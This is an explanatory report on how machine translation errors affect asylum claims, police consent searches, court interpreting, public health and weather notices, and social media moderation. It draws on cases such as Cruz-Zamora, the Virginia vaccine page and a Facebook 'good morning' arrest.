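These errors also make contradictions less useful for detecting lies. Suppose that, with perfect translation, 60% of lying applicants would contradict themselves, as would 20% of truthful ones, because people misremember. If c is the chance of a contradiction with perfect translation and e is the chance that translation adds one, the overall chance is:

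1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)

With e at 45%, the chance of a contradiction rises to 78% for liars and 56% for truthful applicants. A liar is now only 1.4 times as likely as a truthful applicant to have a contradiction on record, down from three times. An official who doesn't know about the translation errors will still treat a contradiction as strong evidence of lying. These figures are invented, and officials don't refuse people over every small slip, but the effect will be similar wherever nobody checks the translation.

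### Afghan claims and an abusive father

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim failed in a US court. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

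The network's founder, Ariel Koren, described another case to the Guardian. A woman fleeing an abusive father called him "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also colloquial for "my father". According to Futurism, an app translated it as "boss" and the authorities denied her claim. An official who read "boss" might have thought she was describing trouble at work, or that she had changed her story when she later mentioned her father.

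Both stories come from Respond, which provides human translators and opposes machine translation in this work, and the published accounts cite no court records. The accounts also disagree about the date and the language. Rest of World dates the discovery of the wrong pronoun to 2020 and says the refugee spoke Pashto. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator describes what seems to be the same case as recent and says the translation was from Dari. There may have been two similar cases, or people may have retold one imprecisely. The error is plausible, but it is harder to know how much it influenced the judge without the written decision.

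The claim that machine translation affects 40% of Afghan cases comes from one translator's estimate. Muhammed Yaseen, who also works with Respond, predicted to Rest of World that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if officials relied on machines. The news site Context reports a different version, in which Koren said that 40% of one translator's Afghan cases had run into problems. Neither figure is a measured rate of wrongful refusals.

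Yaseen reports that in his own tests, the translation tools failed on some Dari words for relatives and on military ranks, which can be vital to the claims of soldiers who fought alongside US forces. Developers have little Dari or Pashto text to train these systems on.

Nobody has established how often machine translation is used in American asylum cases. Rest of World found that several large translation companies had contracts with immigration agencies and advertised machine translation, but this doesn't show that the agencies used it. The agencies had a reason to use it because they faced a large backlog, which PBS News Hour put at 1.6 million applications in December 2022.

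### Officers reading refugees' posts

One official use is better documented. In 2019, ProPublica reported on an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that decides such cases. The manual described free services such as those from Google, Yahoo or Bing as the most efficient way to translate refugees' social media posts, and gave officers step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, which gives refugees legal help, had obtained the manual through a public records request.

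The manual covered only people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status. The country admitted 1,679 of them in 2017, about 3% of all refugees. The agency didn't tell ProPublica whether officers used the same procedure for anyone else. It had said that it would not refuse a refugee based on social media information alone, and ProPublica did not identify anyone refused because of a mistranslated post.

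The manual acknowledged that online translation might occasionally fail on dialect or colloquial language, and left officers to decide whether to ask for an expert. But an officer who can't read the language is unlikely to know when to ask, as Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told ProPublica.

ProPublica asked language professors to try Google Translate on casual tweets. An Urdu sentence about getting many spankings and much parental love became "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer would notice that something was wrong with that translation. A Persian tweet mocking Iranian officials with relatives in the West asked "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated it as "When will you taste America?", which a suspicious officer could take for a threat. Two years earlier, Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian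 man over a mistranslated Facebook greeting.

The agency's own draft review of its social media pilot concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". Another review, from June 2016, found that two cases with potentially damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker who knew the region. Current software would probably translate the professors' tweets better.

### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

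A British judge discovered a machine translation by chance in AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department, which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes the relevant passages. AA was appealing against the refusal of his protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that he and AA had taken part in political activities together in Egypt and that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood.

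YR first said that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. Judge CJ Williams then noticed that it ended by offering to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format", as a chatbot might. When the judge asked about this, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

The judge found it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this because AA's solicitors had not. The judge also regretted that YR, who was due to give oral evidence, had not provided a witness statement with a signed declaration that it was true. The Home Office's representative objected that YR had said more about AA's political involvement than AA had. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT, since a person had been involved in the translation. Because nobody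 contested the translation, the case gives little guidance on how far tribunals should trust one that no person has compared with the original.

If the daughter reads both languages well, her comparison was a better check than most monolingual users have, though as the witness's daughter she is not independent. The leftover sentence showed that someone had used a chatbot, but not whether the translation was accurate. Without it, the judge would have had no obvious reason to ask. An error could easily have mattered, because the Home Office was comparing how two people described the same activities. If YR had called AA a well-known supporter and ChatGPT had written "a leading member", the mistranslation would have widened the gap between their accounts while still reading as good English.

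### Consent to a search in Kansas

American criminal courts have examined machine translation more closely, mostly in disputes over police searches. Police need a driver's consent to search a car if they have no warrant or other legal ground, and the driver has to understand the request.

On 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish and answered aloud. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and heard "yeah, yeah, go". He searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

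In June 2018, in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas barred prosecutors from using as evidence drugs that police found in a car after asking through Google Translate to search it. Google Translate rendered the first version of the question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Two professional interpreters testified that the translation was literally correct but was not how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a car. One of them counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

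The in-car camera recorded his answers, but nobody kept the text Wolting typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen, so the court couldn't tell which question "yeah, go" answered. The government had to prove that the consent was unequivocal, specific, and freely and intelligently given, and the court found that it had not done so.

The government also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith, which sometimes allows courts to admit evidence from an unlawful search. It said that he had relied on Google Translate, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter either. The court answered that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent for a search, especially when more reliable options were available. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

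The government was right that Wolting couldn't have checked an interpreter's Spanish. But an interpreter could have noticed that Cruz-Zamora was confused, rephrased the question, and later testified about what she asked him.

*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a law professor's post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also rejects the good-faith argument. The Supreme Court had excused an officer who relied on a mistaken entry in a database of arrest warrants. But police build such databases to decide whom to arrest, and the databases are usually accurate. According to the post, it is common knowledge that Google Translate gives only a rough translation. That was a fair description in 2018, but the argument weakens as the software improves.

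### Why other courts accepted consent

Other American courts have reached different conclusions. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes the case of Salas Antuna, a driver in Texas. *United States v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (Eighth Circuit, 2020) concerns a bus passenger in Nebraska. Two more drivers challenged searches in *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2021) and *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Sixth Circuit, 2025), which came from Kentucky.

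| Defendant | Request in Spanish | Signs of understanding or confusion | Valid consent? | Evidence allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, 2017 | "¿Puedo buscar?", with gestures | Had opened the trunk when asked in English | Yes | Yes |
| Cruz-Zamora, 2018 | Probably "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", with gestures | Repeatedly said he didn't understand | No | No |
| Garcia-Garcia, 2020 | Request to search his "bolsa" (bag) | Answered five translated questions appropriately | Yes | Yes |
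| Ramirez-Mendoza, 2021 | A sentence using "registrar" | App produced several strange translations | No | Yes, on other grounds |
| Ceja-Torres, 2025 | Exact wording not in evidence | Trooper testified that he showed no confusion | Yes | Yes |

"Buscar" was good enough in Texas but not in Kansas, so the choice of Spanish word doesn't explain these results. The word was also good enough in *USA v. Pavel Leiva* (2016), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, although the trooper said he hadn't used an app for the phrase. Leiva was standing near his car when the trooper asked, so the judges thought it obvious that the trooper didn't need help finding the car.

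Judges paid more attention to how the rest of the conversation had gone. The Kansas court asked whether Cruz-Zamora had really understood and agreed, while the Eighth Circuit asked whether a reasonable officer would have believed that Garcia-Garcia had. Garcia-Garcia's own language expert testified that "bolsa" doesn't usually mean a suitcase but could in context, and the officer had pointed to a ticket for his only checked bag. One Eighth Circuit judge dissented. Under that court's test, a mistranslation that nobody notices may not help the defendant, because the officer had no reason to doubt the answer.

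In Kentucky, the trooper testified that it was obvious when Spanish speakers misunderstood the app, but he wouldn't have known about misunderstandings that weren't obvious. In the translated chats that Robertson and Díaz studied, people asked about far fewer confusing messages than they let pass. The Sixth Circuit found no evidence of a mistranslation, and it mentioned no saved copy of the Spanish questions in its opinion. The lack of such a copy hurt the defendant here, although it had hurt the government in Kansas.

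The Pennsylvania judge, Matthew Brann, did have examples of bad translations. When Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza said her boyfriend was a truck driver, the app translated this as "My boyfriend is a trailer." In another translation, she planned to "mark" her boyfriend, when she apparently meant "call". Brann thought a reasonable officer would have taken steps to make sure she understood the request. He wrote that the app "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". He still allowed the evidence, because her false identification and other suspicious signs gave police enough reason to search without her consent.

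Her argument might have been weaker if the app had made fewer errors. If it had mistranslated only the request to search, Brann would have seen a smooth conversation and an officer with no reason for doubt.

These rulings are also a skewed sample of roadside translations. The officers had found drugs, and the defendants had a strong motive to say they had misunderstood. A driver whose car contained nothing illegal would rarely have reason to go to court.

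Police could avoid much of this trouble by carrying consent forms that a qualified translator has prepared, which Brann called the apparent "gold standard". Forms can also contain errors, and he cites a 2002 case in which a court found one so full of mistakes that it was nonsensical. But police can have a form checked before they use it, and a lawyer can examine it later.

### How judges check a translation

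A judge who doesn't know Spanish can't check the translation any better than the trooper could. The Kansas court noted that Google Translate translated "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" back into English as "Can I find the car". This back-translation was useful mainly because two interpreters had confirmed the problem. Google updates its software, so a test at a hearing doesn't prove what a driver saw on a screen months earlier.

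In Leiva's case, prosecutors proposed an even weaker test. They argued that the trooper had acted in good faith because the iTranslate app would have produced the same Spanish phrase he used. But the app could have been wrong in the same way as the trooper. The court didn't need to decide the point because it had already found that Leiva consented.

The Spanish word "registrar" shows how much judges depend on bilingual witnesses. It can mean "to register", but it is also the ordinary word for searching a car, and a better choice than "buscar". In Pennsylvania, prosecutors offered no evidence of what it meant. They had an FBI linguist's transcript but didn't call her to testify, so Brann declined to assume that either the app or the transcript was accurate. He added that, according to the linguist's translation, the app had turned a question into a statement, which sounded more like an order.

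In Kentucky, Ceja-Torres's lawyers tried to show that Google Translate can get simple language wrong by submitting screenshots in which it rendered "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The judges dismissed the argument as speculation, reasoning that a driver would look confused if an officer asked to "register" his vehicle. But if the Spanish word was "registrar", which also means "search", the translation was correct and a Spanish speaker would have had no reason to look confused.

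So the Texas court accepted the less natural word, while the Pennsylvania court doubted the better one. Brann was still right to insist on evidence, because looking the word up in the same app would have meant using the app to confirm its own output.

### The House of Lords inquiry

British peers have debated whether courts should use more AI for interpreting. The House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Lost in translation* (March 2025) examined interpreting in the courts of England and Wales. According to New Law Journal's *Court access lost in translation* (2025), the committee found poor-quality interpreting, errors that went unnoticed and a complaints process that non-English speakers couldn't use. The committee's chair, Baroness Morris, wrote that the courts struggled to use even their existing technology, let alone prepare for what might come next.

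Slator's *'It's Just Language' UK Lords Blast Lack of AI Use* reported during the inquiry that some peers thought the courts were too slow to adopt AI. Others were more cautious. When the Lords debated the report in September 2025, one peer wanted to know, before the country committed to machine translation, what data the systems had been trained on, mentioning Asian and African languages in particular.

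Replying for the Ministry of Justice, Baroness Levitt said that the ministry did not dismiss AI's potential (Hansard, *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)*, 2025). It had just tried AI interpreting in about 100 languages in eight prisons and was evaluating the results. New contracts, due to start in October 2026, would require interpreting companies to work with the ministry on AI. But a 2022 study for the ministry had found that uncontrolled use of AI in courts could harm justice.

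In an earlier test, which began in 2021 at Westminster Magistrates' Court, speech recognition transcribed extradition judgments with 94% accuracy, which the ministry considered too low to continue the test. If that figure counts words, a 2,000-word judgment would contain about 120 wrong words before translation. Speech recognition has improved since then.

Levitt also defended the existing service. The lack of an interpreter had stopped only 0.7% of criminal trials (about 800 of the 115,000 listed) from going ahead as planned in 2024. As of July 2024, the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had attributed none to interpreting failures, and the ministry had heard of none since. This is weak reassurance, because someone has to discover an interpreter's error before a miscarriage can be attributed to it.

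The complaints process makes interpreting errors less likely to be discovered. The ministry records quality failures and informs the court concerned, but does not publish the data. It accepts complaints only in English and Welsh, although Levitt pointed out that online translation tools are available. Someone who suspects that a court interpreter got their words wrong may therefore have to complain through software whose output they can't read. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the judge is responsible for directing court staff to make a complaint, while both judge and lawyers are concentrating on keeping the case on track.

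### When nobody contests the translation

Cruz-Zamora had a lawyer with a reason to look for errors, an interpreter who could find them and a recording for her to examine. In a contested hearing, each side can also question the other's witnesses, which helped in *State v. Arce* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), a case that involved no translation software. A sergeant stopped Jeffrey Arce, who repeatedly held out his phone so that someone on the line could interpret. She declined and asked in English to search his car. She later testified that she had asked whether he minded, but the record showed that she had said "You're good if we look?" and then "I said you're okay with us looking in the vehicle." She admitted the difference under cross-examination, and both the trial court and the appeal court excluded the evidence.

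A recording can also help the police. Brann describes a Georgia case in which a court accepted consent obtained through an app, partly because a certified translation of the conversation showed that the defendant had agreed.

Appeals are a weaker check on translation. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits would overturn a lower court's findings of fact only if those findings were clearly wrong, and the Sixth gave particular weight to the findings of the judge who had heard the trooper testify. An appeal can correct a legal mistake, but it is unlikely to uncover a translation error that nobody raised at the original hearing.

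Many asylum applicants have much less protection, because the US government generally doesn't provide them with a lawyer and they may not be able to afford one. When an officer reads a refugee's posts, nobody on the other side is there to challenge the translation. People the agency rejects can ask for a review, but advocates told ProPublica that those people usually learn little about why they were rejected. If a case reaches a hearing, the government's lawyer has no incentive to search for a translation error that makes the applicant look dishonest.

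Doubt about a translation tends to count against the side that has the burden of proof. In Kansas that was the government, which had to prove consent, but in an asylum case it is usually the applicant, who has to prove the claim. The Afghan woman would have a much better chance of proving hers if the Dari statement stayed in the file with the English form, because anyone who reads both languages could find the uncle and the October date within minutes.

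## Sending messages and public notices in a language the sender cannot read

Staff who publish a notice in a language they can't read are unlikely to learn of even the clumsiest wording, because readers seldom respond. A health department might publish a page for thousands of people and hear back from almost none of them. An asylum applicant, by contrast, usually meets an official, who may ask why two accounts conflict.

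Readers often can't see the English original, and many couldn't read it even if they saw it. If the translation reads well, they have little reason to suspect a mistake, because the page carries the department's name and looks like official advice.

### From the draft to the reader

Many agencies translate their websites with a widget, a small program that adds a menu of languages to each page. Suppose a county health department writes a page about a new vaccine. A doctor approves the English text, and a web editor publishes it and checks that the menu works. When a reader picks Vietnamese, the widget sends the English text to a translation company's servers and replaces it on the page with the translation. The department typically keeps no copy of the translation. If the company updates its software, later readers may see a different translation of the same page.

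The doctor is responsible for the English and the editor for the menu, but nobody is responsible for checking the Vietnamese, so the first person to read it is a member of the public. The translation company doesn't check it either. Google told the American newsroom Type Investigations (2021) that people should verify translations whenever they use its software in high-stakes contexts such as public health.

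Type Investigations examined 113 public health websites and found that 68 used automatic translation. Google was the provider in every case where the reporters could identify one. They couldn't establish whether anyone checked the translations on any of the 68 sites, and they thought most states were unlikely to have the staff to do it. A widget that offers 90 languages turns a page of 20 sentences into 1,800 translated sentences, and changing one English sentence creates 90 new ones to check.

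### The Virginia vaccine page

The Virginia Department of Health used a Google Translate widget on its website during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the department's list of frequently asked questions, the widget translated "the vaccine is not required" as "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". The mistranslation stayed up for nearly a month, according to Type Investigations. WRIC's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers* credits the discovery to a member of the state's vaccination advisory group, whose concerns reached the press in January 2021.

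The department stood by the translation, and its spokeswoman told WRIC that many Spanish speakers understood it as intended. Some probably did, because "necesaria" can describe something the rules demand. But a reader deciding whether to get vaccinated could just as easily take it as medical advice. The English "required" is slightly ambiguous too. The department later replaced the Spanish with a sentence saying that the law would not force anyone to have the vaccine but that the department recommended it. The software would have been much less likely to make a mistake if the English had been that explicit from the start.

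Nobody knows how many people the page deterred from getting vaccinated. Bell's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* reports that by 13 January Latinos made up 21% of Virginia's COVID-19 hospitalisations but only 9% of those who had received a dose. One mistranslated sentence can't explain that gap, since the earliest doses went mainly to health workers and care-home residents. Correcting the page wouldn't have reached everyone who had seen the error. Two people who work with immigrant communities told Type Investigations that friends and relatives often find such pages and share the contents in WhatsApp groups.

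Apart from Google Translate, the department's main sources of translation were three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services, according to Bell. After the scandal, the department corrected one sentence but didn't change how it produced translations. A month later, its new vaccine registration site used Google Translate again, as Graham reported in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*. A journalist whose first language is Spanish called the result "workable but not adequate", citing "Nombre de pila" for "First name", which is correct but rather formal.

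### Signs, subtitles and office software

Canada has many officials who read both English and French, but some of its notices still contain translation errors. Reevely and Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, describe examples that the federal translation bureau collected. On a sign at what seems to be a security checkpoint, the English instruction is to put keys, coins and phones "in a bin", but the French is to put them "dans une poubelle", which means in the garbage. On a road sign for cyclists, "single file" appears in French as "un seul fichier", which means a single computer file or folder of documents. Either error could have come from software or from careless use of a dictionary.

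The bureau was more worried about civil servants pasting sensitive documents into free translation websites. The government therefore built its own tool, GCtranslate, and extended it to the whole federal public service in June 2026, according to its announcement, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCTranslate presentation* instructs staff to review the output carefully, which an employee who reads no French can't do. It also asks them to consider what harm an error could do when deciding whether to send the text to the translation bureau. They can judge that harm from the English alone. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported in November that the tool had produced many errors in its first six months.

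Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) describes a public-counter app, used in at least 32 county courts, that produced messages such as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever."

Live subtitles allow no time for review. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used Google's software to translate the English subtitles of its international channel into other languages. On 10 February 2025, during a report on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit, some of the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands the "Diaoyu Islands". Japan controls the islands and China claims them under that name. Two days later NHK announced it was ending the service, according to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

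Most checks would probably have missed this error. Chinese speakers normally call the islands "Diaoyu", so a bilingual reviewer looking only for changes in meaning might have let it pass, and a back-translation could well have restored "Senkaku". NHK needed someone who knew its policy on the name, or software that had to use a fixed list of names.

A broadcaster can notice errors much sooner in its own language. In April 2026, for example, the Korean broadcaster KBS streamed the launch of NASA's Artemis II mission with AI subtitles in Korean that turned technical terms into profanity. KBS apologised and corrected the problem immediately, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch* (2026). If the subtitles had been in a language the staff couldn't read, they would have had to wait for a viewer to complain.

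### Weather warnings

A warning translated by hand can arrive too late to help. Bilingual forecasters at the US National Weather Service used to spend up to an hour translating one text, according to Yoksoulian (2026), in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*. Software from the company Lilt, which the service began using in late 2023, takes 5 to 7 minutes for some texts. If a storm warning gives people 15 minutes' notice, a translation that takes an hour would arrive after the storm, and even the software would use up a third to almost half of that time.

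Yoksoulian quotes a researcher who puts the accuracy scores above 95%, but doesn't explain what they measure, so a misspelt word and a missing "not" could count the same. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the Weather Service had set no measurable performance goals for the project. By December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the Weather Service's forecast offices were using the translation software, which covered five languages.

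Warnings are also hard to translate because they consist largely of place names and commands. If software translated "Leave Sweet Home now", a warning for the city of Sweet Home, Oregon, as "Salga ya de su dulce hogar", the Spanish would mean "leave your sweet home now" and would apply to every reader, including people in other towns who would be safer indoors. "Shelter in place" could become "Refúgiese en el lugar", literally "take shelter in the place", and a reader might set out to look for the place. Both translations are invented examples, and both are grammatical.

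Human translators have made this kind of error too. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. A Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the official warning, but Yoksoulian says the literal translation failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. Spanish does have words for a warning, but presumably none carried the Weather Service's specific meaning that the danger is already here or about to arrive. It is impossible to say how many people would have reached shelter after a better translation.

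The Weather Service's translations stopped in April 2025, when its contract with Lilt lapsed. According to OPB's *National Weather Service no longer translating products for non-English speakers* (2025), the agency was already short of staff because of spending cuts, so returning to translation by hand would have been difficult. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) reports that on 24 April the service's parent agency announced it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to be back by the 28th. Grist reported that flash floods hit parts of Louisiana during the gap. It is unclear whether anyone was harmed for lack of a translation, partly because people who miss a warning don't know that they missed it.

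The service sends its phone alerts through a separate system and issues all of them in English and Spanish. GAO found that from December 2019 to December 2024, state and local governments sent most of their phone alerts in English only. Those alerts can include evacuation orders. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English.

### A flawed translation or none

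"If it's wrong, it's not better than nothing," the health lawyer Mara Youdelman told Type Investigations. That is true of a translation already known to be wrong, but an agency has to decide before it knows. Suppose that a share g of readers would act safely after a good translation, n after no translation and w after a misleading one. If m is the chance that the translation is misleading, publishing it does more good than harm on average when:

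m < (g − n) / (g − w)

The acceptable risk of a misleading translation depends partly on how well readers would manage without one. In an invented example, 90% of people who read a night-time evacuation order act safely after a good translation and 10% after a misleading one. With no translation, 40% act safely because they hear from a neighbour or a siren. Publishing is better unless the chance of a misleading translation exceeds 62.5%. Readers of a vaccine page have weeks to ask a doctor or a bilingual relative, so the figures might be 80% with a good translation, 40% with a misleading one and 70% with none. The limit then falls to 25%.

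Current software is much better than either limit in widely spoken languages, though perhaps not in every language a widget offers. But the formula compares machine translation only with no translation. Virginia had nearly a month for a translator to check the page, and a short list of vaccine questions is perhaps an hour's work. The averages also don't show that one error in a public notice can affect many people at once. A mistranslated evacuation order misleads everyone who reads it, while a nurse's mistranslation affects one patient.

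### Safer ways to publish

Much of what agencies need to say in an emergency is predictable, so they can have it translated beforehand. A qualified translator translates a sentence such as "Tornado warning until [time]. Go to the lowest floor now", and during the storm an official who knows only English picks the message and fills in the time. Rules that take effect in 2028 will require American mobile carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages, according to GAO.

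Templates avoid most translation errors but can still fail. The official may choose the wrong one, or have no template for the emergency, such as a chemical leak. Words and dates inserted into a template can also cause errors. In Russian, the ending of a town's name changes depending on the sentence, and some readers take "03/04" as a day in March while others read it as April. There is little direct evidence on how well people understand template alerts compared with machine-translated ones. The main argument for templates is that a bilingual person can check them in advance.

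For less urgent texts, a translator can correct a machine draft before publication. Certified professionals reviewed 113 sections of AI translation for a court in Orange County, California, between October 2024 and April 2025. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* reports that 80% of the Spanish needed no changes and 3% had major errors, compared with 57% and 4% of the Vietnamese. A translation widget, which publishes without review, would have left the major errors in place.

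Agencies can also write better English. Bittle (2026) explains in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information. A faithful translation will keep both faults. Savoldi and colleagues recommend short sentences as one way to prevent common translation failures. "Go inside. Stay inside. Close the windows" is easier to translate than "Shelter in place", and clearer to English speakers too. Translations still need checking after the English is reworded, because rewording sometimes made them worse in the web-form experiment by Zouhar and colleagues.

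Printing the English beside the translation lets a bilingual relative compare the two, as on a discharge sheet. A daughter who saw "not required" next to "no es necesaria" could have told her parents what the department meant. Including both languages is easy on a website, but a phone alert has less room, and the second language may push the command off the screen.

Readers can report errors only if somebody can receive the report. A good system would let them press a button labelled in their own language and would save both texts as displayed, because the widget's output may have changed by the time anyone looks. The report should go to a person who reads the language. Otherwise staff will have to translate the complaint with the same software that made the error. Without an easy way to report mistakes, readers may just laugh at them. Seol (2026), writing in Korean for the news site iNews24,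 describes a Japanese sign at Seoul's Gimpo Airport so badly translated that Japanese travellers called it one of the airport's attractions. Readers will also be more likely to report absurd errors like this one than errors in natural sentences such as Virginia's, which they may believe.

Many sites rely on a label to warn readers about machine translation. The National Center for Cultural Competence's *Translation Toolkit* carries a disclaimer that automatic translations should be "used with caution". A reader who needs the translation because they don't know English can hardly act on that advice. Research cited by Savoldi and colleagues found that users prefer warnings and guidance to having doubtful translations withheld, so labels are worth having. Sites would make them more useful by explaining that no person had checked the text and giving the phone number of someone who speaks the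 reader's language.

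## Moderating posts through machine translation

Moderators at social media companies decide whether posts break rules against threats, hate speech and other harmful content. When a post is in a language they don't know, they may have to judge it from a machine translation. An error can lead them to remove a harmless post or leave a threat online. They can't check the translation against the original, and the post's author knows what it meant but never sees the translation.

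### From the post to the decision

Suppose someone posts a comment in Tamil. A multilingual model can take the Tamil as input and estimate the probability that it breaks a rule, or software can first translate the comment into English and then score the translation. Typically, the company automatically removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores and sends some of the rest to a moderator. Moderators also review posts that users report.

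Scoring the Tamil directly avoids translation errors at that stage, but a moderator who knows no Tamil still needs a translation. *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, quotes staff at US companies who describe moderating from translations. Reviewers sometimes saw posts that software had translated into English, with no indication of the original language. One company assigned posts at random so that reviewers would apply the same rules everywhere, and a post from South Asia could go to someone in Europe or Africa. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a post was in Tamil can't ask a Tamil-speaking colleague about it.

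Moderators also have little time. Those interviewed for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift.

### A missed insult and an invented threat

A leaked Facebook document shows that the company used Google Translate to put borderline posts into English for review, and it includes examples of what such moderators read. Lien and Vishwanath discuss four of its Mandarin posts in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. Google translated one, which meant "You go die", as "Monkey". The person who posted it seems to have spelled the insult by sound, starting with the character for "monkey". Google translated another post as "Die loyal fans", which sounds like a threat. The researchers give its meaning as "Dead Chung's fans", but the phrase is also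 ordinary Mandarin for "die-hard fans". A moderator who reads only the English might leave up the first post and remove the second.

Lien and Vishwanath showed the translations to people in the United States and the Mandarin originals to people in Taiwan, and asked whether each post broke rules against hate speech, violent content or sexual content. The two groups differed significantly on three of the four posts. Mandarin readers were more likely to object to "You go die" and to a post calling someone a devious woman, a term Google had translated as "thief". English readers were more likely to object to "Die loyal fans".

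The experiment was small, and the groups differed in country as well as language. The researchers also excluded 36% of the English respondents and 12% of the Mandarin ones for objecting to two or more harmless posts, such as "Happy Birthday, son!" The researchers had accurate English translations but didn't show them to anyone. Showing them to a third group, in the United States, would have helped separate the effect of the translation from that of the country.

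A moderator has little chance of spotting such errors. "Monkey" could be a pet name, a racist insult or a comment on a photo of a monkey. Posts are often short and full of slang, so strange English doesn't necessarily mean a bad translation.

Because real threats are rare, most posts that read as threats after translation can be harmless, even when the software is very accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that one post in 1,000 is a threat, and that translation preserves 90% of threats but makes one harmless post in 1,000 look like a threat. In a million translated posts, 900 real threats and 999 harmless posts would read as threats, and 100 real threats would look harmless. If a moderator removed everything that read as a threat, more than half of the removed posts would be harmless.

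### Two errors that became public

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. They discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him, according to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. The photo had made the translation more believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before.

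No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's other details. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reports that Facebook admitted its translation system had made an error. The police were not moderating Facebook, but a moderator who saw the same photo and translation would have had the same reason to act.

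In 2023, Instagram's translation feature added the word "terrorists" to some users' profiles. 404 Media reported on a man who tested it after a friend noticed the problem. His profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." When he entered only the Arabic phrase, Instagram translated it as "Thank God."

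Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". Six days later it still hadn't explained the cause, according to 404 Media. The software may have learned to associate "Palestinian" with "terrorist" from its training text, which would explain why the Arabic phrase didn't produce the error by itself. People seldom translate their own profiles, so those affected could easily have missed the error.

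### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Moderation in the original language can also go wrong. In 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, and examined internal data and individual removals.

It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators shortly before the crisis. More Hebrew posts that broke the rules therefore stayed up.

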